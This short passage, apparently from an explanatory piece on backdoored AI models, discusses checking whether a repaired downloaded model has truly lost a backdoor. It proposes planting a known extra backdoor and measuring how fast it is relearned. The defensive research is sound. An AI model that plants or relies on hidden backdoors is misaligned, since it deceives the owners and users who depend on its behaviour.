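Researchers can run all these tests because they planted the backdoor themselves, but the owner of a downloaded model can't run them without the trigger. An owner who planted an extra backdoor and left it out of the repair, as the previous section suggested, could check how quickly the repaired model relearns it. If the model relearns it much faster than a clean model learns it, the attacker's backdoor could also return quickly.
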